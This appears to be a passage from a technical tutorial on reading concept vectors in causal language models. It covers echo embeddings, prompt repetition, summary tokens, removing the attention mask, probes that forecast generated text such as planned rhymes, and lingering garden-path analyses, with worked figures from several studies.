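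In the first row, "Edmund" can draw only on itself. In the fourth row, the same word in the second copy can draw on all three tokens of the first copy, including "stole". For a text of any length, the attention weights have the same block structure:

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} A_{11} & 0 \\ A_{21} & A_{22} \end{bmatrix}$$

The blocks $A_{11}$ and $A_{22}$ describe attention within each copy and are zero above the diagonal. The block $A_{21}$ describes attention from the second copy to the first, and the mask removes none of it. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026) extends this matrix to *k* copies. The fraction of nonzero blocks with no masked entries is then (*k* − 1)/(*k* + 1), which is one third with two copies and two thirds with five.

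Causal attention still applies. The watch story has 29 tokens, so if the second copy follows immediately, its first "Edmund" is at position 32. That token's prefix contains the complete story, including the sentence that names the thief.

For the same reason, nothing after position 32 can affect the reading. A researcher who needs only this state can therefore stop the second copy at "Edmund" and run 32 tokens instead of 58. One attention head computes 435 weights for a single copy of the story, 528 for the shortened input and 1,711 for two full copies. A researcher who wants to read every token in the text still has to run both copies in full.

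A second copy of the text can draw on the whole text, but it is not equivalent to an encoder because it has to work from the first copy's one-sided states. In an encoder, every state can draw on both sides from the first layer onward. *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) proves that a causal transformer can reproduce the states of an unmasked one if its input is padded by roughly one text length for each layer of the unmasked model. The proof constructs suitable weights, so it does not show what an existing model will do with one extra copy.

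### Echo embeddings

Springer and colleagues introduced this use of repetition in 2024 under the name "echo embeddings". An embedding is a vector that represents a text, and two texts with similar meanings should have similar embeddings. A common method averages the final-layer states of all the tokens. To see how this can fail in a causal model, compare three sentences:

- She loves summer but dislikes the heat
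- She loves summer for the warm evenings
- Summer is her favorite but not the temp.

The last sentence is closest in meaning to the first. But the sentence about warm evenings opens with the same three words as the first, so the states at those words are identical in both. Averaging therefore makes the sentence about warm evenings look more similar to the first than it is.

To make an echo embedding, Springer and colleagues ask the model to rewrite a sentence, supply the same sentence as the rewritten version, and average only the states of the second copy. They first tested whether the early tokens of that copy contain information about the sentence's ending. GPT-4 wrote sentences with identical openings and different endings, and the researchers averaged Mistral-7B's states over just the opening of the second copy. This average was usually closer to that of a sentence with a paraphrased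 ending than to that of a sentence whose ending had a different meaning. The opening words were identical, so the difference had to come from the endings in the first copy.

They then averaged over complete sentences and tested which of two candidates was closer to a query. When the difference in meaning was in the second half of the sentences, ordinary embeddings did poorly and echo embeddings did well. Both methods worked when the difference was in the first half. This control makes it less likely that repetition simply improves all embeddings.

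The last token can attend to the whole sentence without a second copy. Its embeddings achieved high accuracy on the sentences that differed in the second half, though still lower than echo embeddings. When Springer and colleagues added one random token to the end of every sentence, last-token embeddings performed poorly, while the average over the second copy still performed well. A concept vector read at the last token of a story could be similarly sensitive to an irrelevant closing phrase.

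Without fine-tuning, echo embeddings raised Mistral-7B's average score on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, a collection of tasks such as search and clustering, from 45.88 to 55.07. Llama 2 models improved by 5.6 points at 7 billion parameters and 10.5 at 13 billion. After fine-tuning, Mistral's gain shrank to 0.7 points, from 63.98 to 64.68.

Some of the large gain without fine-tuning is possible without repetition. A prompt that asked for a one-word summary, with the embedding taken from the last token, scored 54.96, although its performance varied much more with the wording. Springer and colleagues also do not know why a gain remains after fine-tuning, when the last token could in principle learn to represent the whole text. The last token may do worse because it draws on earlier states that encode only the text up to their own positions, or because its fine-tuning starts from a much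 lower level.

### Labels and names in the second copy

An embedding of a whole text can improve without any single token becoming more informative about its own role. Kukić and colleagues tested individual tokens by fine-tuning seven models to label each token in a sentence, for example as part of a person's name or as the word that reports an event. The table gives F1 scores for four of the models, averaged over four datasets. The repetition column uses five copies in total.

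| Model | Repetition | Mask removed in the middle third of layers | Mask removed in all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 83.79 | 83.35 | 83.34 |
| Gemma-7B | 82.84 | 81.79 | 79.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.18 | 79.73 | 78.86 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 79.69 | 76.60 | 75.39 |

RoBERTa, the better of the two encoders, scored 78.53. Repetition's lead is within the margin of error for Mistral but clearer for the smaller Qwen model. The comparison slightly favours repetition, because the table reports each model's score at the number of copies that gave it the best average. Most of the benefit came from the first extra copy, and scores usually levelled off after two to four.

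These models learned to use the copies during fine-tuning. Researchers who extract concept vectors usually don't fine-tune the model, so they may not see gains of the same size. Springer and colleagues tested several repetitions without fine-tuning and found that more than one repetition did not help.

The closest precedent for a reading at a name is *On Entity Identification in Language Models* by Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025). They gave five causal models inputs such as "Alice went to Paris. Alice went to Paris" and took the state at the last token of the name in the second copy. They tested whether these states separate people and places that share a name, such as Georgia the country and Georgia the US state, and whether they group different names for the same thing.

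To measure this, they reduced the states to 20 dimensions, chosen using the correct labels, and checked how well each entity's states clustered. The clustering score, where 1 is perfect, was about 0.8 to 0.9 for shared names and 0.66 to 0.8 for varying ones. In Llama 2 7B, the score for shared names rose from 0.38 before the first layer to 0.87 after layer 8 of 32. Later layers separated varying names less well.

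So a state in the second copy can be used to identify whom a name refers to. The baselines were random vectors and fixed word vectors, not states from the first copy, so we can't tell from the scores how much the repetition helped. Many of these entities were also probably familiar from training, whereas a model can learn who an invented character like Edmund is only from the story.

### Repeating the prompt to get better answers

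Repetition also improves answers. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested the effect of repeating the whole prompt on seven commercial and open models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February and March 2025. Across 70 combinations of model and benchmark, without asking for reasoning, repetition significantly improved results in 47 and significantly worsened them in none. At the paper's lenient threshold of *p* < 0.1, chance alone would produce three or four significant improvements and as many significant declines.

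The largest reported gain came from a task designed to suit the method, in which the prompt lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th. The model processes the first copy of the names before it reaches the question, but repeating the prompt places the question before the second copy. Repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21.33 to 97.33 percent. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help, so the gain did not come from length alone.

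When Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, repetition helped in 5 of 28 comparisons, hurt in 1 and made no significant difference in 22. They point out that models often begin their reasoning by restating the question, which already puts a second copy after the first. *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-32B. Repeating the question raised accuracy by 3.09 points on average when the prompt asked for a direct answer, but by only 0.67 with default prompts.

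In Ok and Lee's experiments, reasoning also reduced how much performance dropped when the passage came last. The gap fell from 14.72 to 7.47 points in the 21 models. In Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger commercial model, it fell from 11.84 to 1.97.

Models that reason before they answer may therefore gain little from a repeated prompt, but a researcher who reads concept vectors may still need one. Reasoning adds tokens after the text and doesn't change the states at earlier tokens. So a model can identify the thief correctly by reasoning, even though its state at Edmund's first mention contains nothing about the theft.

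### What repetition changes besides access

A model that has read a passage once can often reproduce it by copying. A state in the second copy may then represent which word comes next and little about what the ending means for Edmund. *Copying Before Suppression* also examines attention heads that seem to copy a repeated name. The experiment keeps the prompt fixed and replaces only the value vector that a head reads at the name's first mention with one from a prompt containing a different name. This tests whether the head passes on the particular name or only detects that a name has recurred. The heads behaved as expected of copying heads.

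Copying can produce a false success when the evidence directly follows the name, as in "Edmund stole the watch" and "Edmund sold the watch". At "Edmund" in the second copy, a model that is copying will predict "stole" in one version and "sold" in the other, so a probe can separate the versions without any representation of guilt. A neutral sentence between the name and the evidence removes this shortcut too. Varying how the evidence is worded also helps, because a probe then cannot rely on one copied phrase.

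When a passage appears twice, a researcher can estimate how much a model copies by comparing how well it predicts each token of the second copy with and without the first. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) makes this comparison because a model can predict some words of a passage from those just before them. A large improvement shows that the model uses the first copy, but the model may also be interpreting the text.

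Repeating the story also makes the input unusual. Without a phrase such as "Here is the story again", the second "At eight Edmund opened the shop" could describe the next morning. Even with such a phrase, the extra text may shift the states in ways unrelated to guilt, as a padding prompt did to the states of Gemma 2 in the experiments by Aleksandrov and colleagues. A threshold that correctly separates guilty from innocent readings for single copies may therefore be wrong for second copies, so the researcher should set the threshold using repeated stories whose answers are known.

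Two full copies need about twice the computation in the feed-forward networks and nearly four times as much in attention for long texts, and a very long document may not fit twice. The added delay can still be small because a model processes a prompt's tokens in parallel. Leviathan and colleagues measured no increase except in the Claude models with very long prompts. A researcher who reads an intermediate layer can save more time by stopping the model there. Kukić and colleagues ran three copies through 24 of Mistral's 32 layers about as fast as one copy through all of them. Counting only the number of tokens and layers, the three copies required 2.25 times as much computation, so the single copy had presumably left part of the hardware idle. The slowdown would be greater for long stories.

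The most important limit is that a second-copy vector cannot support a claim that the model recognised Edmund as a thief when he first appeared. If "thief" is readable at his name in the second copy, the model has connected the ending to that name after reading the whole story. In normal use, a model usually reads a document once, so it has no second copy in which to make that connection.

### Adding a summary in front

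The whole story can also reach an early token in compressed form. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Causal2Vec*, use a small bidirectional encoder with 110 million parameters to read the text first. They average the encoder's states into one vector *h*, and a small network converts it to the size of the language model's token vectors:

$$C = \sigma(h W_1^{\top}) W_2^{\top}$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are trained matrices and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. The model receives *C* as an extra token between the instruction and the text. Every token of the text can attend to *C*, so even the first mention of Edmund can draw on a summary of the ending.

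On 30 embedding datasets, this token raised a fine-tuned Mistral-7B's score from 64.84 to 65.44. Including the token's own final state in the embedding raised it further to 65.85. Using up to eight such tokens brought no further gain. On the full benchmark, Lin and colleagues report 66.10, compared with 64.68 for echo embeddings, but the comparison is only approximate because the two results come from different versions of Mistral. The method's running time was close to that of the plain model.

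The added encoder makes concept vector readings much harder to interpret. If a probe detects guilt at Edmund's first mention, the encoder may have identified the thief and passed the answer to the language model. A single summary vector may also encode that the story has a thief without linking the theft to Edmund. The language model has changed too, because Lin and colleagues trained it to use the new token.

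Token Prepending, an earlier method, avoids the separate encoder. At each layer, it puts the last token's state from the previous layer at the front of the sequence. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) replaces this single summary with one for each block of text to preserve more information. In both methods, information from the end of the text reaches early positions in later layers, so the proof for ordinary causal models no longer applies. Because the summaries come from the model itself, these methods suit interpretability better than an added encoder does. But Lin and colleagues found no clear gain from Token Prepending in fine-tuned models. Mistral-7B scored 64.93 with it and 64.84 without it.

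### Changing the attention mask

Developers can let every token draw directly on the whole text by replacing the causal mask with zeros. This leaves the weights unchanged, but they were learned when no state contained later text, so developers usually train the model further. *DMRetriever* (2025), a family of search models for disaster management, removes the mask from Qwen3 models and trains them to predict hidden words from the text on both sides. *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) turns a causal model into a diffusion model and keeps a frozen copy of the original as a teacher.

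The change can also be gradual. *How Do Decoder-Only LLMs Perceive Users?* (2026) describes a schedule in which position *i* can attend up to position min(*i* + Δ, *n*) in a text of *n* tokens, and Δ grows during training. When Δ reaches 25, the first "Edmund" at position 3 can attend to position 28, where the watch story names the thief.

Removing the mask often helps less than one might expect. Lin and colleagues compared causal and bidirectional versions of several models after the same embedding training, and the bidirectional versions did worse except in Mistral-7B. They suspect that Mistral's original training was unusual. Consistent with this, Springer and colleagues found that removing Mistral's mask raised its fine-tuned score slightly, from 63.98 to 64.23, still below the 64.68 for repetition. In the labelling experiments, full removal scored almost as well as repetition for Mistral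 but more than four points worse for Qwen3-1.7B, so a good result with Mistral is a poor guide to other models.

*Learn Before Represent* (2026) also got better embeddings with causal attention than with bidirectional attention, after training a model to compress text into a few special tokens. It suggests that changing the mask disrupts what the model learned under the old one, and that bidirectional attention allows shallow matching between words. The comparison measures only final performance, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

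Some converted models change only part of the mask. *PreDiff-LM* (2026) keeps attention causal in the prompt, to preserve the computation the original weights were trained for, and uses bidirectional attention only for the text the model generates. The state at each token of a story in the prompt would therefore still depend only on that token and the ones before it.

A vector from a converted model describes that model. The original causal model may represent guilt in a different direction.

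### Matching the method to the question

The right method depends on what the researcher wants to learn.

| Research question | What to read | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Can this vector detect guilt at a name? | A name with the evidence moved in front of it | Whether it works when the evidence comes in the original order |
| Can the model connect the ending to an early name when it rereads the story? | The name in the second copy | Whether the model uses that state to answer questions |
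| Which person or event does each word in a finished document refer to? | The second copy, or a model fine-tuned without the mask | How the original model represents this in a single reading |
| How similar are two texts as a whole? | An echo embedding, or a model with a summary token | Which character the similarity concerns |
| What did the model represent when the name first appeared? | The first mention in the original text | Nothing about the ending beyond what the prefix suggests |

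Shared-prefix pairs are a good test of rereading. The researcher reads "Edmund" in both copies of each version and trains a separate probe for each copy. The first-copy probe should score exactly 50 percent, as before. If the second-copy probe does better on new pairs, the difference must come from the first copy's ending. The control stories in which Edmund is always innocent are useful here too.

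## Early readings of text the model is about to write

When a model generates text, its states help determine what comes next. The state at the last token of the prompt produces the probabilities for the first new token, and every later token can attend to it. In a story that someone else wrote, the model's states don't affect whether Edmund is guilty. But if the model is writing the ending, its state at Edmund's first mention can hold a forecast of his guilt and may also make the model more likely to write that he is guilty.

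Causal attention limits the model's states in the same way while it writes, because each new token joins the prefix only after the model has chosen it. An early reading that correctly predicts the ending is therefore a forecast, while a reading taken after "The thief was Edmund" can reflect that sentence. How accurate a forecast can be depends on how the model chooses its tokens.

### Greedy and sampled decoding

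At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, and sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. If *P* is the prompt, *U* the random draws and *F* the continuation, then

$$F_{\text{greedy}} = g(P), \qquad F_{\text{sampled}} = g(P, U)$$

With greedy decoding, the prompt determines the whole continuation, apart from rounding differences, so running the model to the end gives a perfect forecast. A probe does far less computation and reads only a single state, so it may fail to predict an ending that is already determined. With sampling, the random draws happen later and are independent of the early state, so no early reading can predict them.

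Suppose a model finishes a story that begins "At eight Edmund opened the shop", and Edmund turns out to be guilty in 90 percent of its sampled endings. The best forecast of his guilt at the last prompt token is then 0.9. This is P(concept | prefix) again, but here the probability describes the model's own endings. A probe that predicts "guilty" is right for about 90 samples in 100. It cannot identify the other ten, because all 100 samples start from the same state.

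Once the model has written a sentence, a better forecast is possible. Suppose 85 percent of samples continue with a sentence that makes guilt certain, and 15 percent with one that leaves its probability at one third. The average probability of guilt is still 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 1/3 = 0.9. But the best possible accuracy rises from 90 percent to 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 2/3, or 95 percent, because the prefix now includes the first randomly sampled tokens.

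The greedy ending can differ from most sampled endings. Suppose every innocent ending begins with "Martin", which has a probability of 0.10, and the guilty endings begin with twelve other words at 0.075 each. Greedy decoding picks "Martin" and makes Edmund innocent, although he is guilty in nine out of ten samples. A probe trained on greedy endings would learn a label that is wrong for most sampled endings.

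### Forecasts at the end of the prompt

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, tested what probes can predict about a response before the model writes any of it. They used eight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding, and trained small neural networks as probes on the states at the end of the prompt. The probes predicted, among other things, the length of the response, the number of reasoning steps, which animal a story would introduce, and whether an answer would be correct. They beat random guessing on the classification tasks, and their predictions of length and reasoning steps correlated with the actual numbers. They also worked, though less well, on a second dataset for each task.

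These results show that the states can be used to predict something about the response. Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because the prompt's wording often reveals a lot about it too. For example, a classifier given only the words can learn that a request for an essay leads to a longer answer than a request for a date.

*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Its probes used the last prompt token to predict which ingredients a model would leave out of a dish. Every probe beat the 65.0 percent accuracy of always giving the most common answer. But only probes at some layers beat the 77.4 percent accuracy of giving the most common answer for each ingredient, and they did so by a modest margin. The model's own statements about what it would avoid were right 87.8 percent of the time. Dong and colleagues found the opposite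 for response length, where the probes' forecasts were much better than the models' own estimates.

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, compared a probe with a rival explanation, prompt length. He gave 444 programming tasks to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and ran unit tests on its first attempt at each; 40.1 percent passed. He trained a linear probe to predict the result from the hidden state at the last prompt token. The probe is scored by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5.

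| Input to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| State at the last prompt token | 0.881 |
| The same state with the linear effect of prompt length removed | 0.842 |
| Prompt length alone | 0.657 |

These are averages over 50 random splits, and Di Cicco chose the layer using only the training part of each split. Prompt length therefore explains little of the probe's success, but difficulty could explain much more. The benchmark mixes easy, medium and hard tasks, and he did not test the probe within a single difficulty level. If half the tasks were easy, with a 90 percent pass rate, and half were hard, with a 10 percent pass rate, a classifier that detected only difficulty would have an AUC of 0.90, slightly higher than the probe's.

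Because the study made only one attempt per task, it cannot distinguish a state that represents "this task is hard" from one that represents a mistake the model is about to make. It supports the claim that the state can rank tasks by the model's chance of success before the model writes any code, which would be enough to decide which answers to check more closely.

Persona vectors, which researchers working with Anthropic introduced in 2025, raise a similar problem. They are directions for character traits such as sycophancy. One of their uses is to project the state at the last prompt token onto the vector and compare the result with how strongly the response shows the trait. Imagine one system prompt that encourages flattery and another that discourages it. The projections are 1 and 0, and the responses score 80 and 20 on average, with a standard deviation of 10 among samples from the same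 prompt. With equal numbers of samples, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{30}{\sqrt{30^2 + 10^2}} \approx 0.95$$

The projection is constant across responses to the same prompt, so it can't predict how those responses differ. The vector could be detecting only the instruction. A correlation across prompts that all contain the same instruction would be better evidence that the projection forecasts the response.

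A probe can also read information from a state that has little influence on the outcome. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) repeated the test in which a model adds an animal to a story. For Llama-3-8B, the probe reached an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 in every layer but the first. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the states at the last prompt token, at all layers, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model tested, the other prompt's animal appeared in fewer than 10 percent of cases, and most stories kept their original animal.

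The rest of the prompt was unchanged, so the model could still draw on the story's first sentence when it chose an animal. The experiment shows that the state at the last prompt token is rarely enough to redirect the choice. It does not settle whether states at several positions together redirect it.

### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming couplets provide the best-known evidence that an early state can affect a much later word. In a 2025 Anthropic study of a model's internal mechanisms, Claude 3.5 Haiku was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers broke the model's activity into features, components that each represent roughly one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

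Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the line end with "a powerful habit" instead, as *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) recounts. Jacopin (2026) gives further details of the study in *Planning or Improvisation?*. In one poem, the researchers intervened at each position, and only the intervention at the line break had any effect. In a sample of 25 poems, adding features for another word made the line end with that word in 70 percent of cases. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems.

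This supports the claim that, in some poems, the state at the line break helped cause a word several tokens later. A probe could not support a claim this strong. Causal attention allows this effect because "grab it" comes before the line break and suggests both rhymes.

Results vary across open models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict the rhyme word from states at the line break. In the largest Qwen3, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 models, these probes clearly beat probes at the first token of the new line. In ordinary text, probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies did.

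Ma and Rui then tested whether the models used this information. They paired first lines that ended in different words, such as "fright" and "fear", and replaced states from one line with states from the other. The table shows how often the second line took on the other first line's rhyme when they replaced a position's states at all layers.

| Model | Replaced at the last word of the first line | Replaced at the line break |
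|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. The other models apparently used the first line's last word when producing the rhyme, although probes could read the rhyme at the line break in the two other large models. The exact percentages are uncertain because each comes from 100 samples but only five pairs of lines. This uncertainty is too small to explain the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the rest.

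Which models do this depends on more than size. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering at the line break changes the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B, which is smaller than Gemma-3-12B. Gemma 2 9B also has a feature for words that rhyme with "night" that is active at the line break. In Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding feature is inactive at the line break, and steering there does not work.

Jacopin tested four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters and found no plan at the line break. Replacing the line break's states at every layer changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. Adding a feature for a rhyme word at the line break made that word the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples but left the rhyme unchanged. An intervention can therefore strongly affect the next token without changing the ending, so a researcher has to measure the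 effect at the later word.

Hanna and Ameisen call something planning only if the early representation of a later word both causes the model to write that word (forward planning) and shapes the words that lead up to it (backward planning). For example, Qwen3-14B continues their prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", the article that "accountant" requires. Features for "accountant" are active before the model writes "an". Setting such features to zero made the models less likely to choose "an" where it was correct.

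Hanna and Ameisen found forward planning but little backward planning in couplets. In the larger Qwen3 models, steering at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme in about 40 percent of cases. The words before the rhyme also changed, but they fit the new rhyme no better than the original words did.

Dong and colleagues mention two explanations that Wu and colleagues tested in 2024 for why a state contains information that is useful for later tokens. Under "pre-caching", the model prepares information that helps with later tokens but not with the next one. Under "breadcrumbs", information that helps with the next token is also useful later. The features for "accountant" fit the breadcrumbs explanation because they help to choose "an". The line-break state in Gemma-3-27B is a better candidate for pre-caching, although the coming rhyme may also influence the words in between.

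### Accuracy by position in generated text

The best possible forecast never gets worse on average as the text grows, because each prefix contains all the shorter ones, but a particular probe can still become less accurate. Dong and colleagues measured the accuracy of their probes for story animals and answer correctness throughout the response. Accuracy was high at the start, dipped in the middle and recovered towards the end. They suggest that the models represent an overall plan at first, then mainly the next few words, and then the outcome more clearly again as it gets closer.

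But they trained these probes at the end of the prompt and applied them unchanged at later positions. A concept's direction can change with the text before it, as the truth directions did when a model was told to lie. The dip may therefore mean that the probes no longer fit states in the middle of a response. Training a separate probe for each position would show whether the information itself becomes harder to read.

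*LARFT* (2026), a study of how well models follow length instructions, probes for response length at the first and last generated tokens. At the first token, the model has yet to write nearly all of the response, so a good prediction is a forecast. By the last token, the model has written the whole response. The probe can then read a running count, which is available from the second layer onward, so high accuracy at that point is not evidence of planning.

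By contrast, evidence that builds up token by token is hard to detect at the earliest tokens. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) tried to identify which version of a model had written a text. They created between 2 and 20 versions of one model, each of which added its own random vector to the states while writing. They then ran the finished texts through the unmodified model and trained a classifier to identify the version from the state at each token. Its accuracy was close to chance (1/*N* for *N* versions) at the earliest tokens and much higher at later ones. With two versions of Llama-3.1-8B writing news text, the classifier was right for 90.5 percent of tokens, and a majority vote over each text was right 99.1 percent of the time.

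The added vector was in the writing model's states from the first generated token. The unmodified model receives only the text, so it can distinguish the versions only by word choice. Suppose each token multiplies the odds of the true author by 1.05. With two candidates, the probability of the true author is 51 percent after one token and 99 percent after 100. But a forecast from the writing model's own states can be accurate before that model has written any words.

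### Telling a forecast from a property of the prompt

A probe may predict an outcome because it detects something in the prompt that correlates with that outcome. For example, *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) trains probes on activations from just before a model starts to reason, to predict whether the reasoning will justify an answer that the prompt hinted at. Such a probe could predict well by detecting only how tempting the hint was, without detecting any commitment by the model to an answer.

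Sampling many continuations from each prompt gives the probe a more precise target. With 100 endings per story opening, a researcher can estimate a guilt rate of 90 percent with a standard error of 3 percentage points. A good forecast should rise and fall with these rates across openings. If another language model, given only the openings, estimates the rates as well as the probe does, the probe may only be detecting how suspicious each opening is. Dong and colleagues propose averaging over about ten samples, or training probes to predict the whole distribution of outcomes, but leave both to future work.

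Comparing continuations of the same prompt removes differences between prompts. At the last prompt token, the continuations all have the same state, so the AUC must be 0.5, much as for shared-prefix pairs. A few tokens into the ending, the states differ, and a probe may separate endings in which the character turns out to be guilty from the others. The prompt alone cannot explain this separation, but obvious words such as "Martin hid" might, so the probe should also beat a classifier given only the text so far.

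A state can also represent an ending that the model does not go on to write. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models keep information about correct continuations they do not use. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) tested whether a probe could read such unchosen routes from a model's states before it answered. An early version of the test was flawed because a probe that could detect the chosen route could identify the unchosen one by elimination. A story with only two suspects has the same problem, since detecting who will be guilty also reveals who will be innocent. In a corrected version, the probe was right 52.1 percent of the time, not significantly better than chance. Sion takes this as a limit on what that probe could detect and does not conclude that the model failed to represent the other routes.

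To show that an early state helps cause the ending, a researcher has to change the state and sample again. If adding an "innocent" vector at the last prompt token reduces the share of guilty endings from 90 to 60 percent, and adding a random vector of the same length leaves it near 90, the state can influence the ending.

A continuation can easily depart from its forecast when the text is changed instead of the state. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that normally appeared more than 99 percent of the time, such as Einstein among the scientists. When they began the model's reasoning with a sentence about avoiding that item, it appeared in only 7 to 44 percent of the lists, depending on the model and the reason given.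 A probe at the end of the prompt would have made the same forecast in both conditions, because the state there was the same.

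## What later tokens do with an early state that has been overtaken

Suppose the watch story includes a correction: "The thief was Edmund. Correction: the thief was the customer." The model computed the states at the first statement without the correction, and every later token can still attend to them. Only the states at the correction and after it can reflect the correction. If someone then asks who took the watch, the model can draw on both statements, and causal attention does not determine which one it will use. A vector that someone reads, patches or steers at the first statement therefore comes from a claim the story later contradicts, but it may still affect the answer.

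### A reading that the sentence rules out

"While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" seems to say that the man hunted the deer, until the verb "ran" shows that "the deer" begins a new clause. Linguists call this a garden-path sentence, and the abandoned reading can still influence what people say next. In 2006, van Gompel and colleagues asked people to complete fragments such as "While the nurse washed". People gave the verb an object 33.6 percent of the time after reading a garden-path sentence, compared with 29.1 percent after a version with a comma that prevented the misreading.

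Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, tested whether causal models show the same effect. The study covers 24 open models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters, 22 of which took part in every experiment on how one sentence influences the next. Each model received one of these sentences, followed by an unrelated one about, for example, a nurse and a baby:

| Version | First sentence |
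|---|---|
| Garden path | While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. |
| Comma | While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods. |
| True object | While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods. |
| Verb that takes no object | While the man slept the deer ran into the woods. |
| The same with a comma | While the man slept, the deer ran into the woods. |

For the second sentence, Ding compared two ways to place a comma:

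$$L = \log P(\text{While the nurse washed the baby,}) - \log P(\text{While the nurse washed, the baby})$$

A higher *L* means that the model leans more towards making the baby the object of "washed".

A higher *L* after the garden path than after the comma version would not prove much, because the model might simply have picked up the writer's habit of leaving out commas. Ding therefore subtracted the effect that the missing comma has after "slept":

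$$A = (L_{\text{garden path}} - L_{\text{slept}}) - (L_{\text{comma}} - L_{\text{slept, comma}})$$

The two sentences in each bracket have the same punctuation, and both brackets compare the same two verbs. If the four values were 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2, *A* would be 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7. What remains, which Ding calls the residue, requires both a missing comma and a verb that can take an object. In that case, a model would build the object reading and then have to give it up.

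The residue averaged 0.72 nats, which roughly doubles the odds of the object reading. It was 76 percent as large as the effect of a noun that really is an object, measured by replacing the garden-path sentence with the true-object sentence. The residue was positive in all 22 models and clearly above zero in 21. When 12 of the models wrote their own completions, it raised the share with an object by 5.0 percentage points on average.

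Two further controls tested simpler explanations. "While the man hunted they ran into the woods" also lacks a comma, but "they" cannot be an object. The garden path's effect was still 0.47 nats stronger, so the missing comma explains at most about a third of the residue. "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods" contains the words "hunted the deer", but its grammar rules out the object reading. This sentence typically produced 12 percent of the garden-path residue, but 45 percent in Llama-3.1-70B, so some larger models also respond to the word sequence itself.

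Ding chose the formula after seeing results from two models, and that choice could have favoured the effect. The residue appeared again in 48 sets of sentences that Ding had set aside, but its median was smaller, at 0.36 nats.

### The states that carry the old reading

At "the deer", the garden-path and true-object sentences have identical states because they share every word up to that point. The comma version's states are different. Such differences can be large before the deciding word arrives. In *Garden Path Traversal in GPT-2*, Jurayj, Rudman and Eickhoff (2022) tested sentences like "The captive walked into the dark cave lit by torches tried to escape". They found that just before "tried", GPT-2's state was nearly at a right angle to its state in an unambiguous version.

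Ding used activation patching to find which states carry the residue. In the garden-path sentence, Ding replaced the states of "the deer" at every layer with those from the comma version and let the model recompute the rest of the sentence. The next sentence then attended to a mixture of old and new states. In one test, only the states at "the deer" were new, and in another, only those at the main clause, "ran into the woods". The table shows how much of the residue remained, where 1 means all of it.

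| Model | New states at "the deer" | New states at the main clause |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.28 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.01 | 1.94 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.01 | 1.89 |
| Pooled over nine models | 0.37 | 1.01 |

Most of the residue therefore comes directly from the states of "the deer", which the model computed before it reached "ran". In the two largest models, almost none of the residue remained after these states were replaced, although the margin of error allows up to about a fifth. When the replacement states were instead computed under the object reading, in a slightly different context, 70 to 111 percent of the residue remained in seven models. The drop therefore comes mainly from removing the object reading, and little of it comes from the act of replacing states.

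Replacing the main-clause states nearly doubled the residue in the largest models because those states have an opposite effect. After a model processes one clause that begins without a comma, it predicts another more readily, which Ding calls adaptation. The clearest sign is the low surprisal of a second garden-path sentence. The effect is larger when the deciding word in the first sentence had higher surprisal.

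The adaptation can hide the residue in a model's output. Llama-3.1-70B wrote 17.6 percentage points fewer completions with an object after garden paths than after comma versions, the reverse of the human result. Up to 29 percent of the models' completions after a garden path were themselves garden-path sentences. When Ding excluded these, completions with an object were more common after garden paths in all 12 models. An output that agrees with the corrected reading therefore does not show that the old state has stopped affecting the model.

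A probe can read the old analysis from the states of "the deer". Ding trained one to tell objects from subjects on sentences without commas, then tested it on sentences with commas. It was right 96 to 99 percent of the time in all seven models, so it had not just learned to detect punctuation.

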